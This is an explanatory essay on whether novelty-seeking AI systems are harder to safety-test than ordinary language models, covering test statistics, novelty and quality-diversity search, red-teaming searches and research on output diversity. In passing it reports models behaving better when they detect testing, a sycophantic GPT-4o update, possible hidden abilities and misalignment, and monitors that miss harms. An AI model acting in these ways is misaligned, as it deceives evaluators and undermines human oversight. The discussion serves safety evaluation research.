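A small change in how a chatbot is used can greatly weaken the evaluator's conclusions. Suppose she has her 1,000 harmless answers, but a tenth of the chatbot's use shifts to something her sample did not include. The bound of 0.3 per cent still applies to the other nine tenths. She has no bound for the new tenth, where every answer could be harmful, so the most she can guarantee is a failure rate below 0.9 × 0.3 + 10, or about 10.3 per cent. Testing a million more of the old requests would only bring this down to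 about 10 per cent. In general, with n harmless answers and coverage c, the bound is about c × 3/n + (1 − c), and more testing of familiar cases does not reduce the second term.

That is a worst case, and the new uses will usually be much safer. But a more reassuring estimate requires information beyond the test results, such as knowledge of what the new users want or what the model can do.

The assumption regularly fails for ordinary language models. New groups of users arrive with different requests, and people who want to misuse a model change their approach when the first one fails. Developers give the model tools, so that a model that could only write a letter to the landlord can now send it, or search the tenant's email for the lease. They also update the model itself, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and strictly speaking, test results for the old version apply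 only to that version.

The assumption can fail even if the users, the tools and the model all stay the same, because a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Its outputs in tests then come from a different distribution than its outputs in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, lists as a limitation that models may detect tests more often than Anthropic believes.

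Most of these changes are deliberate. A company knows when it is about to release an update or add a tool, so it can test again first, and it can update its tests when usage changes. A system that selects for novelty moves away from its tested outputs in normal operation, so there may be no comparable moment to test it again.

### Recognising a failure

The evaluator also has to recognize when something has gone wrong. The rule of three does not require a list of possible harms in advance, because she can read 1,000 answers and count anything that alarms her. But if she misses a harm, she counts that answer as harmless, and the bound comes out too low. The users who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its release missed a harm, since they seemed to like the model.

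The realistic experiment by Jones and colleagues covered 10,000 requests, with at least 100 answers for many of them. That was too much for anyone to read, so a program had to check each answer for a word chosen beforehand. The method can forecast how often a model will do something the evaluator has described, but not a type of harm that nobody has thought of.

The Good-Turing estimate measures only how often new kinds of output appear, so testers can use it without naming any harm. It cannot show by itself whether the new kinds are dangerous. Somebody has to check them, which can be slow. If each output took as long to check as Anthropic's attack on the reduced AES cipher, the evaluator's sample would be very small.

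### What evaluators rely on in practice

Given these limits, assessments of the most advanced models rest on much more than test statistics. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the danger that its models are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. The company argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It supports the second claim with experience from earlier models, experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that monitoring and restrictions on what the models can access would probably stop much of the harm if it were wrong.

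METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on the company's safeguards and training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

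Evaluators can avoid much of the sampling problem if they can show that a model is unable to carry out a catastrophic plan, because it then does not matter how many of its possible outputs their tests missed. They still have to test the limits of its abilities, but they can do this by pushing it as hard as possible on a few demanding tasks, without covering everything it might write.

Such limits don't last, however, and it can be hard to tell when a model has passed one. Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR had much more access this time. It agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

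European rules call for a similar mixture of evidence from companies. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

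The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits companies to "open-ended testing" that looks for unexpected behaviours, the limits of a model's abilities and emergent properties. Here "open-ended" means that the tests should go beyond a fixed list of questions, not that the model keeps inventing things. The chapter does not specify how many such tests to run or how to interpret tests that find nothing.

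Companies also commit to estimating how likely and how severe each major risk is, though a rating such as "moderate" is enough. They set levels of ability that would require stronger safeguards, including at least one that the model has not reached. They leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some of what the model can do or its abilities improve later. After release, they keep watching for problems.

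Two provisions directly address the same-distribution assumption. A company has to describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for safety would no longer hold. It also has to revise that case if the model gains tools, receives further training or is used in substantially different ways. If the company deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new assessment before putting the new version on the market.

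### Which of these grounds carry over

The argument from limited ability is the one most likely to apply to an open-ended system too. A program that invents recipes can surprise everyone, as AlphaGo did, but it cannot empty a bank account. This weakens the special-problem view for present systems, since an evaluator who relies on what a system cannot do has less need for tests that cover what it will do. The argument fails if the system can extend its own abilities while it runs, because the evaluator would then have to judge what it might become able to do. It also fails for ordinary language models as developers make them more capable, so it does not give much support to the shared-problem view either.

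Testers' experience with earlier systems is less likely to help them assess an open-ended one. Anthropic can compare a new language model with a series of similar ones it has trained and watched in use. But two runs of an open-ended system may go in quite different directions, and a good record from one would then be weak evidence about the next.

Monitoring looks better suited to the problem because a monitor checks outputs as they appear, so nobody has to foresee them. But an evaluator relying on a monitor needs to know how often it misses something harmful, which she learns by testing it on examples. If later outputs are unlike those examples, the same-distribution assumption fails for the monitor too. Restrictions on access are more robust. As long as the restriction holds, a program with no internet connection cannot send an email, whatever outputs it generates.

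The European code could also be adapted fairly easily. Its safety chapter is written for models, though companies must consider the surrounding software as far as they can foresee it. They must also finish an assessment before releasing a changed model. This rule suits changes that someone decides to make, and may not suit a system that changes as it runs. However, companies already have to run lighter tests at set points, defined by time or by the amount of computing a model uses. For an open-ended system, they could add a test after every 10,000 outputs. How long each test stayed informative would depend on how quickly the system's new outputs came to differ from its earlier ones.

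## How a search for novelty selects outputs, and what that does to test coverage

A system with a novelty objective moves away from what evaluators have tested at a rate that depends mostly on how it measures difference and how many candidates it can choose from.

### Rewarding difference alone

The simplest method is novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) proposed in *Abandoning Objectives* for problems where aiming straight at the goal makes it harder to reach. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when someone tries to pull her fingers out. To get free, she first has to push them further in. A search that rewarded only outward movement would never find this solution.

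In their main experiment, they evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The search repeats these steps:

1. Run each network and describe what its robot did. In the maze, the description is simply the place where the robot stopped.
2. Compare this description with those of the other current robots and of the robots in the archive, and pick out the k most similar ones, called its nearest neighbours. The researchers choose k.
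3. Average the distances to these k neighbours. The average is the robot's novelty score.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a set threshold.
5. Make new networks by randomly altering and combining the highest-scoring ones, and return to step 1.

As a formula, the novelty of a behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

where μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its neighbours scores 3. A robot in a crowded corner, with neighbours 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away, scores only 0.2. (In the maze itself, Lehman and Stanley used squared distances.)

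One of their mazes had dead ends that led close to the goal. A search that rewarded robots for stopping near the goal solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs. Novelty search solved it in 39, although it never rewarded a robot for getting closer. The same program with random selection succeeded in 4 runs, so aimless wandering alone does not explain novelty search's success.

Novelty search works because it rewards behavior unlike what it has already found, but that same feature should worry an evaluator. Lehman and Stanley also applied the method to two-legged robots, whose first attempts at walking tend to end in a fall. Once the archive contains a few ways of falling, a robot can earn a high score only by staying upright for longer. Tests of the early robots would therefore provide a lot of information about how they fall but none about where they go once they can walk.

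### Adding quality and interest

Novelty search keeps useless candidates if they are new. Quality-diversity search looks for candidates that differ from one another and are good of their kind. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it with the example of designing robots. The user chooses a measure of performance, such as speed, and some dimensions of interest, such as height and weight. These dimensions form a grid, with one cell for short, light robots, another for short, heavy ones, and so on.

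MAP-Elites first places some random designs in the cells for their height and weight. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, alters a copy of the design in it, and measures the speed, height and weight of the result. The new design goes into the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot. Over time, the grid comes to hold the fastest robot found for each combination.

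The algorithm never calculates a novelty score, but it always keeps a design that reaches an empty cell, however slow that design is. Some cells may never be filled, either because no robot of that height and weight is possible or because the search has failed to find one, and the map doesn't show which.

Both methods need someone to write a formula that defines difference, and a search can satisfy most such formulas in trivial ways. For example, a household robot could keep rearranging the silverware in slightly different ways forever. To avoid this, *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the learning program could already do.

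The OMNI paper tested its method in a two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring variations, such as collecting a different number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks. OMNI gives more weight to tasks with high learning progress, meaning that the program's success rate at them is changing quickly. It then multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001, so the program hardly ever practises them. Programs trained this way learned better than programs that practised tasks at random or chose them by learning progress alone.

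With MAP-Elites, an evaluator can list the cells before the search starts and consider what might go wrong in each. OMNI, however, can work with an endless supply of tasks, and nobody can list in advance everything that a language model will rate as interesting.

### What selection does to coverage

An example with invented numbers shows how selection affects coverage. Suppose every recipe has a place on a scale from 0 to 1, and recipes close together on the scale have similar hazards. The food inspector has tested recipes at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Each result also applies to recipes within 0.05, so her tests cover everything from 0.05 to 0.45. The program draws recipes independently at random, and 90 per cent of them fall in this range. If it serves every recipe it draws, her tests cover 90 per cent of what it serves, however long it runs.

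With a novelty objective, the program draws N recipes each night and serves the one farthest from its nearest tested recipe. Every recipe inside the covered range is at most 0.05 from a tested recipe, and every recipe outside it is farther away. So the program serves a covered recipe only when all N candidates are covered, which has probability 0.9ᴺ. Coverage is 35 per cent when N is 10, and about 0.5 per cent when N is 50.

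Whether harm also rises depends on which uncovered recipes are harmful. Suppose 1 per cent of the recipes the program draws are harmful, and all of these lie outside the covered range. The table shows how often the program would then serve a harmful recipe if the harmful ones were scattered at random among the uncovered recipes, and how often if they were the farthest from the tests.

| Candidates (N) | Coverage | Harmful dinners, if scattered | Harmful dinners, if farthest from the tests |
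|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 59% | 4.1% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 6.5% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 9.9% | 39.5% |

The special-problem view has no better argument than this one. The same-distribution assumption fails here even though nobody has updated the program, changed its tools or asked it for anything new. Extra testing of ordinary recipes helps little when there are many candidates. If the inspector raises her coverage of the program's draws from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that her tests cover the selected recipe is 61 per cent with 50 candidates, but it falls below 1 per cent again with 500.

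A defender of the shared-problem view can fairly point out that the program could have served any of the same recipes without the novelty objective. Every recipe it picks was among its random draws, and selection only changes how often it serves the strange ones. A chatbot with 90 per cent coverage and a million uses a day also produces 100,000 uncovered outputs daily, far more than a program that invents one dinner a night. That number may matter more than the share of outputs left uncovered to an evaluator who fears a single catastrophic output. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the next output is likely to be safe should care more about the share, which the novelty objective changes greatly.

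### Measures that ignore what matters

The calculation assumes that the program measures novelty on the same scale along which the tests generalise. It might instead measure novelty by spices, and a recipe's spices might be unrelated to its place on the inspector's scale. In that case, choosing the most unusually spiced of 50 recipes affects coverage no more than choosing one at random, and coverage stays at 90 per cent for any N. If spices are loosely related to hazards, coverage will fall, but more slowly than in the table.

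*Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper, argues that what novelty search explores depends on the beliefs of whoever defined the behaviours. Experiments with robots suggest that the choice of measure matters a great deal in practice. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compares novelty search with random sampling for finding distinct behaviours in groups of simple robots. When the researchers described behaviours with features hand-designed for such swarms, novelty search found between 18 and 32 per cent more distinct behaviours than random sampling, depending on how the researchers grouped the results. When they used a general image-recognition network that had never trained on swarms, random sampling found more.

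Similarly, when Lehman and Stanley described each robot in the maze only by its distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Two robots in different places can be equally far from the goal, so the search treated them as the same and discarded useful variety.

An evaluator should look at the novelty measure before looking at any outputs. If the developers have written it as a formula, she can work out which properties it will push the system to vary, and test those more thoroughly. Chatbot evaluators rarely know so clearly in advance what users will ask.

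An assessor should not count on the novelty measure being irrelevant to safety. Developers want the measure to reflect differences that people care about, which is the purpose of OMNI. A program that explores new ways of preparing food, and not just new spice mixtures, is more inventive but also more likely to reach a new hazard. As novelty measures improve, fewer of them will probably be irrelevant to safety.

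### Spaces that fill up

The calculation also assumes that the inspector never adds to her four tests. Suppose instead that she tests each new recipe as it appears, and that the program has so many candidates that it can always find one at the farthest possible point. It first serves a recipe at 1, then one at 0.7, then at 0.55 and 0.85. After nine dinners, every point on the scale is within 0.05 of a tested recipe, so coverage is 100 per cent. Choosing the farthest recipe each time moves the program away from her existing tests, but it also lets her cover the whole space much faster than random draws would.

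Some experimental evidence supports this more hopeful picture. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) measured how much of the range of possible outcomes candidates could reach through random changes, and how evenly they covered it. Novelty search did better on both measures than searches that selected for performance or at random, which tended to concentrate on one part of the range.

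However, the inspector's tests covered none of the nine new recipes when they appeared, so she could not have vouched for any of them in advance. Her tests help only with what comes afterwards. Someone therefore has to hold back each new recipe until she has checked it, or keep the program isolated until the space is full.

Novelty search also needs a limited space of possible behaviors. Lehman and Stanley argue that many such spaces are limited, because a robot's body and the laws of physics allow only so many kinds of movement. But when they removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs. Robots could now earn novelty by stopping somewhere new in the empty area outside, without learning anything about the maze. Rewarding robots for approaching the goal worked no better, succeeding in 2 of 100 runs. An evaluator who tested each robot as it appeared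 would never finish, and would learn very little from most of them.

Even a bounded space may be too large to test fully. Ten well-placed tests cover a scale from 0 to 1 if each covers a tenth of it. But if recipes vary in six independent ways, with ten values to test for each, covering every combination takes a million tests.

A search can cover nearly all of a space and still miss a serious failure. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) demonstrated this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, each with a known severity between 0 and 1. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and the researchers treated every cell it found as repaired. The highest severity among the remaining cells was 0.95 at both 55 and 82 per cent coverage, 0.62 at 96 per cent, and 0.15 when only one cell was left.

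They also proved that the share of cells covered can never, on its own, put a useful limit on the worst one left. It limits the average severity and the share of bad cells. For a limit on the worst case, an evaluator needs to know how far an untested case can be from the nearest tested one (r), and how fast severity can change with distance (L). If no tested case is worse than ε, then no case at all is worse than

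ε + L × r

In the recipe example, r is 0.05 once the scale is full. If harm can rise by at most 2 units for each unit of distance, no untested recipe is more than 0.1 worse than the worst tested one. With only the original four tests, the farthest recipe is 0.6 from a test, so the limit on harm is ε + 1.2. This limit is uninformative because harm cannot exceed 1 anyway.

This defines precisely when an output is close enough to a tested one. But L can be very large for real outputs. The texts for the safe and the dangerous bean stew are almost identical, so a distance measure that compares wording would need a huge L, which would make the guarantee worthless. A measure that compared hazards directly would do better, but somebody would have to know the hazards first.

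### Testers can search for novelty too

Evaluators can use the same kind of search in red teaming, where people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method, used quality-diversity search to find varied ways of making a language model misbehave. Curiosity-driven red teaming, from the same year, trained a language model to write test requests and rewarded it partly for their novelty.

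These methods look for new ways to trigger kinds of failure that testers already have in mind. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) went further and let a language model invent the tests. This model, which they call the scientist, is given a sample of earlier tasks from an archive and proposes a new task and a way of scoring it. It discards any proposal too similar to tasks already in the archive. A second model, the subject, attempts each task that is kept, and the result goes into the archive.

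With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about ten cents each. Human reviewers judged 92 per cent of the tasks clear and valid. Some of the failures would have been hard to guess. When GPT-4o was asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and change "dog" to "cat", it did not replace "dog", but it solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues.

At the end of the run, about 20 per cent of the scientist's proposals were still new, so the search had not run out of things to find. This figure resembles a Good-Turing estimate, but it doesn't measure how often users would meet something untested, because the scientist was trying to be original rather than imitate users.

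Evaluators can also hold the request fixed and look for variety in the answers. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,024 independent tries, but most of the other answers will be near-identical refusals from which the evaluator learns nothing. Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty (2026), in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models*, found that a small set of deliberately varied answers exposed failures about as well as 1,024 independent ones, with 8 to 29 per cent of the computation. Training models on these failures also made them safer than training them on failures from independent sampling.

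The math is the same as in the recipe example. Choosing the strangest candidates makes rare failures appear more often, which is harmful when people use the outputs but useful when testers are looking for failures.

An elaborate search seems more worthwhile when the space is large and failures are rare. In *Manifold of Failure* (2026), researchers used MAP-Elites to map how language models fail. When they replaced it with random requests, the share of the map they filled fell sharply for every model they tried. *STELLAR* (2026) describes a search-based tool for testing applications built on language models. In safety tests, simpler methods sometimes found as wide a range of failures on weaker models, but the tool did best on stronger ones, where failures were harder to find. On a grid of only 25 cells, however, Shihab and Afrin found failures in 40 per cent of the cells with MAP-Elites, and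 in 48 per cent with either random search or trying every cell.

An evaluator who knows a system's novelty measure can run a similar search in isolation and examine the strange outputs before anyone else meets them, which somewhat weakens the special-problem view. In the recipe example, she could try the nine new dinners in her own kitchen. But this only helps while her search stays ahead of the system's. A month of testing may not cover what the system reaches in its second year, and she has to spend time checking every output, which the system does not have to do.

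### What these searches miss

A search for failures does not show how common they are in ordinary use, because it does not sample ordinary use at random. The rule of three does not apply to deliberate attacks for the same reason. An evaluator also needs random tests drawn from ordinary use.

Some failures are also too rare to find with any realistic testing budget. An answer with a probability of one in a million has only about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in 1,024 independent samples. Varied sampling improves on this, but Hajra and colleagues compared it with 1,024 independent answers per request, so their results provide little evidence about failures that such a sample would almost certainly miss.

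A search can only vary what its designers tell it to vary. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, found that collections of harmful requests with a rich vocabulary could be concentrated in a few kinds of harm, such as violent crime. An evaluator who measured novelty by wording would have thought them varied. Shihab and Afrin likewise note that entirely new kinds of failure may lie outside their own grid.

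The model that proposes the tests misses some areas. When Lu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist and kept the same subject, they got 2,873 new tasks instead of 1,330, including some in areas that GPT-4o had not reached. Each scientist also judged which of its own tasks were new, so Claude Sonnet 3.5 may have produced more partly because its standard was more lenient. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists together. All their tasks were single exchanges of text, so they reveal little about what a model does over a long job with tools.

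A person, or more often a program, then has to recognise the failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) checked its automated judges in three applications. Their F-scores, which combine the share of real failures a judge catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.63 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Lu and colleagues' judge scored 0.86 against human opinion overall, but it was somewhat too generous and agreed with people less on very difficult tasks. This weakness matters because an evaluator looking for dangerous new abilities cares most about the difficult tasks.

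### Searching without entering forbidden regions

All these methods judge an output after it appears. Researchers could test how well the outputs of a novelty search can be judged beforehand by making that judgement part of the search. Ecoffet and colleagues suggested such a benchmark in 2020, called Selective Discovery. The search has to discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

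They also described a version for MAP-Elites, in which the search is given a list of wanted cells and a list of forbidden ones. It has to find very good solutions for the wanted cells without ever discovering a high-scoring solution for a forbidden cell. They thought it might do this by using information about how the cells are related in meaning.

The benchmark is directly relevant to the dispute because every crash is a failed assessment in advance. The search must predict whether a behaviour is safe before running it, using only what it has learned from earlier behaviours. If crashes became more frequent as the behaviours grew stranger, that would provide the measurement missing from the case for the special-problem view. If the search learned what makes robots crash, and crashes became rarer, that would be good evidence that evaluators can judge behaviours they did not foresee. A fair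 test would also count the crashes of a program that picks behaviours at random, to separate the effect of novelty from the general difficulty of the task.

Nobody appears to have published a run of either version. The nearest work comes from robotics and control. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022) adapts MAP-Elites to plan the movements of a simulated pendulum, which has to swing upright without passing through angles between 20 and 30 degrees. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity* (2022) is closer to the benchmark, since its robot builds a varied collection of movements as it learns. Before each movement, the robot's software predicts where the robot will end up and rules out any movement predicted to be unsafe.

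A search that rules out behaviours it predicts to be unsafe can still try unsafe ones, because the predictions can be wrong. In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), for example, a damaged humanoid robot had to find a new way of crawling, using a MAP-Elites map of about 1,500 behaviours, without putting too much force on its body. In runs of 30 trials, a method that chose only behaviours it estimated to be safe still made up to ten unsafe attempts for three kinds of damage, and 14 for a fourth.

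## How varied language models' outputs are, and what happens when variety is raised

A language model could write an enormous number of different texts, but it tends to give the same few answers when people ask it the same question repeatedly. This counts somewhat against the shared-problem view, which treats ordinary language models as steady sources of novelty. If researchers made a model's outputs more varied and the model became less safe, that would be some evidence for the special-problem view.

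### Asking the same question again

In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,100 requests that different people would answer differently, such as "Tell me a riddle" or "List a capital city in Africa". They wrote 100 themselves and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. They gave each request to 20 language models, ten separate times per model, and counted how many of the ten answers were really different.

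Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as different. There were too many answers to compare by hand, so the researchers trained a program on 1,000 pairs they had labelled. Its labels matched people's on 79 per cent of a further 100 pairs, so the counts are somewhat rough.

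Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.76 different answers out of ten on average, and GPT-4o gave 2.88. Small models often gave more varied answers. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the average fell from 5.66 to 3.25 and then 3.03 as the models grew from 2 to 9 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers also answered their own 100 requests, giving eight answers to each. They expected answers from a group at one university to be less varied than those from people in general, but the group's answers were still more varied than those of most of the models.

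Users can get more variety by asking for a different answer while the earlier ones are still in the conversation. The conversation then serves as a small archive and the request as a novelty objective, so any user can turn a chatbot into a novelty search. This gives some support to the shared-problem view, but the search normally ends with the conversation, and the next user starts again from the common answers.

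Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found similar repetition on a larger scale. They asked more than 70 models each of 100 open-ended questions 50 times. They then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and computed how closely the lists matched. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical.

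Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. That contrast exaggerates the repetition because answers to the same question share a subject, and Jiang and colleagues warn that the comparison is not matched. The examples are more persuasive. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the 1,250 results formed two main clusters, the larger describing time as a river and the smaller as a weaver. Choosing tokens much more randomly reduced the repetition only a little, and 61 per cent of pairs still scored above 0.8.

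Different models' outputs also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. This could help evaluators, because what they learn from one model may apply to others. But a fault they miss in one model may also be present in many others.

Both sets of figures mostly describe models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### A million poems

Ten or fifty answers to a question can show what a model usually writes, but not what it writes once in 10,000 tries. Matthews and Hamilton (2026) collected enough output to look at both in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had 19 models write a request for each combination, so that one request's wording would not skew the results. Sixteen models then answered the requests, producing 1,130,888 poems.

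Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. Other word choices were typical of particular model families. Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26 to 53 per cent of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2 per cent. Ministral models began about one poem in six with "in twilight's hush".

Rhymes were similarly concentrated. The most common 1 per cent of a model's rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 per cent of all the rhymes it used, compared with 12 per cent in a collection of 1,442 published poems by people. The true gap is probably smaller, because each model wrote about 70,000 poems. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1 per cent includes more pairs and usually accounts for more of the total. Matthews and Hamilton also caution that the human collection was not balanced across forms and subjects, and that published poets are unusually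 inventive.

Even so, every model made a wide range of rarer choices. Counting only rhymes at most two lines apart, the least varied model used 9,817 different rhyming pairs and the most varied used 20,077. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write varied poems but seldom do.

The tail also included "unrelentless", which is not a word but appeared in 20 of the roughly 350,000 poems by models in the Qwen family. An evaluator who read 1,000 of those poems would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it, and would be equally unlikely to find a dangerous output that was just as rare.

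### Why later training narrows the outputs

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge body of text. They then train it further to be helpful and safe, a stage called post-training. Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Developers may then train the model on people's preferences between answers, or use reinforcement learning to reward good answers.

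Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attribute the narrowing in fine-tuning to two effects. The model mostly learns the most common patterns in a fairly small set of examples and learns too little from the rare ones, and it loses some of the variety it learned in the first stage of training. They tested this on six models. In one of them, Mistral-12B, standard fine-tuning raised a score for overlap in wording between answers from 12.7 to 44.5 out of 100. When they asked the fine-tuned model for a funny joke ten times, seven of the jokes were about atoms that make up everything or a chicken at a séance.

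Training on human preferences can narrow the outputs further. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the effect to typicality bias, people's tendency to prefer familiar text when comparing answers. A model trained on their choices will favour familiar text too.

Reinforcement learning can also concentrate a model's outputs on a few answers, even if it rewards every correct answer equally. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) explains that the reward depends on how often the model is right, and not on how it divides its attempts among different correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 60 per cent of the time and by method B 20 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong otherwise. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.8. In a simple version of this training, the model keeps a score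 for each option and converts the scores into probabilities. Each update changes an option's score in proportion to

p × (r − r̄)

where p is the option's probability, r is its reward and r̄ is the average reward. Method A's score rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and method B's by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Method A was three times as likely as method B before the update, and is now about 3.25 times as likely. The model practises method A more often, so it gets more reinforcement for it, although method B is just as good.

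Training data also affects how varied a model's outputs are. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) measures variety at different training stages of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions and the data. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same training methods had different effects on variety depending on the data. Some of the models normally reason in writing before they answer. Preventing this did not restore the lost variety, and it made their answers worse.

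Language models' outputs sometimes have almost no randomness. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to choose evenly at random among several options gave the same one more than 94 per cent of the time. For some requests, the model's scores for two options differed by more than 14, which makes one option more than a million times as likely as the other. Users can make the probabilities more even by raising a setting called temperature, but doubling it from its usual value of 1 would still leave odds of about 1,000 to 1.

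The same models could *describe* an even distribution correctly. A technique called verbalized sampling uses this ability. For example, a user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The right request can therefore recover some of the variety that post-training suppresses.

### What a predictable bulk means for testing

Most of a model's answers to a given request belong to a few common kinds, and the rest are spread thinly over a great many rare ones. Suppose 95 per cent of a model's outputs are divided equally among 20 common kinds, and the other 5 per cent equally among 5,000 rare kinds. Suppose also that seeing one output of a kind is enough to judge the others. The table shows the average coverage after different amounts of random testing, for this model and for a more varied one whose rare kinds make up 20 per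 cent of its outputs. (All these figures are invented.)

| Outputs tested | Coverage, 5% rare | Coverage, 20% rare |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 95.5% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 98% | 99.6% |

For the repetitive model, the first hundred tests provide nearly all the coverage, and the next 9,900 add about one percentage point. Testing therefore works well for learning how the model usually behaves but poorly for ruling out a single catastrophic output, because the tests keep missing the rare kinds.

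The more varied model has lower coverage until testing becomes very extensive, after which it has higher coverage. Its rare kinds of output come up more often both for users and in tests. Variety is therefore not always bad for assessment, provided that the evaluator can run many tests and the model doesn't change afterwards.

The outputs of a system with a novelty objective change as it runs, because it avoids whatever is already in its archive. A varied language model has no archive, so its coverage doesn't fall just because it keeps running.

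These measurements suggest that language models produce novel outputs much less often than the shared-problem view implies. They do not refute that view's first premise, since a rare output can still surprise everyone. They also mostly cover repeated answers to the same request, whereas real users make an enormous range of requests. A model that always gives the same answer about wallets can still be unpredictable when given an unsolved problem in mathematics, as the discoveries of 2026 demonstrated.

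### Why more variety might make a model less safe

In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues that whether variety is good depends on what people want from a model. Someone who is brainstorming wants many different ideas. Safety calls for consistency, because a model that refuses to explain how to build a weapon should refuse however the request is phrased. Training for one of these aims changes the model's whole output distribution, so it can damage the other.

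The paper is conceptual and contains no experiment, so it cannot establish how large the damage is. One of its examples suggests that the two aims can often coexist. When a person asks how to manage severe chronic pain, a good answer offers a range of treatments and never recommends a dangerous dose. A model can vary the treatments it suggests while consistently avoiding dangerous doses. It could also word its refusals to help with a weapon in many different ways, which would make its outputs more varied without making it less safe.

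Hajra and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism. Safety training makes unsafe answers rare but does not necessarily eliminate them, so anything that flattens the model's probabilities, such as a higher temperature, can make those answers more likely again. Training for variety may not have this effect if it rewards variety only among answers that are also good.

### Rewarding variety directly

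Several training methods are designed to reverse this narrowing of outputs. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes DivPO, which keeps good but rare answers, and CRPO, which rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, developed a method called DARLING. During training, the model writes eight answers to each request. One program scores their quality, and another judges which of them mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it, and its reward is

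quality × diversity

For example, suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them are the same pun on "bug". Each pun differs from two of the three other jokes, so its diversity is ⅔. If a pun's quality is 6, its reward is 6 × ⅔ = 4. A joke unlike the other three has a diversity of 1, so its reward is 5 even if its quality is only 5. Training therefore makes the model more likely to write the distinct joke.

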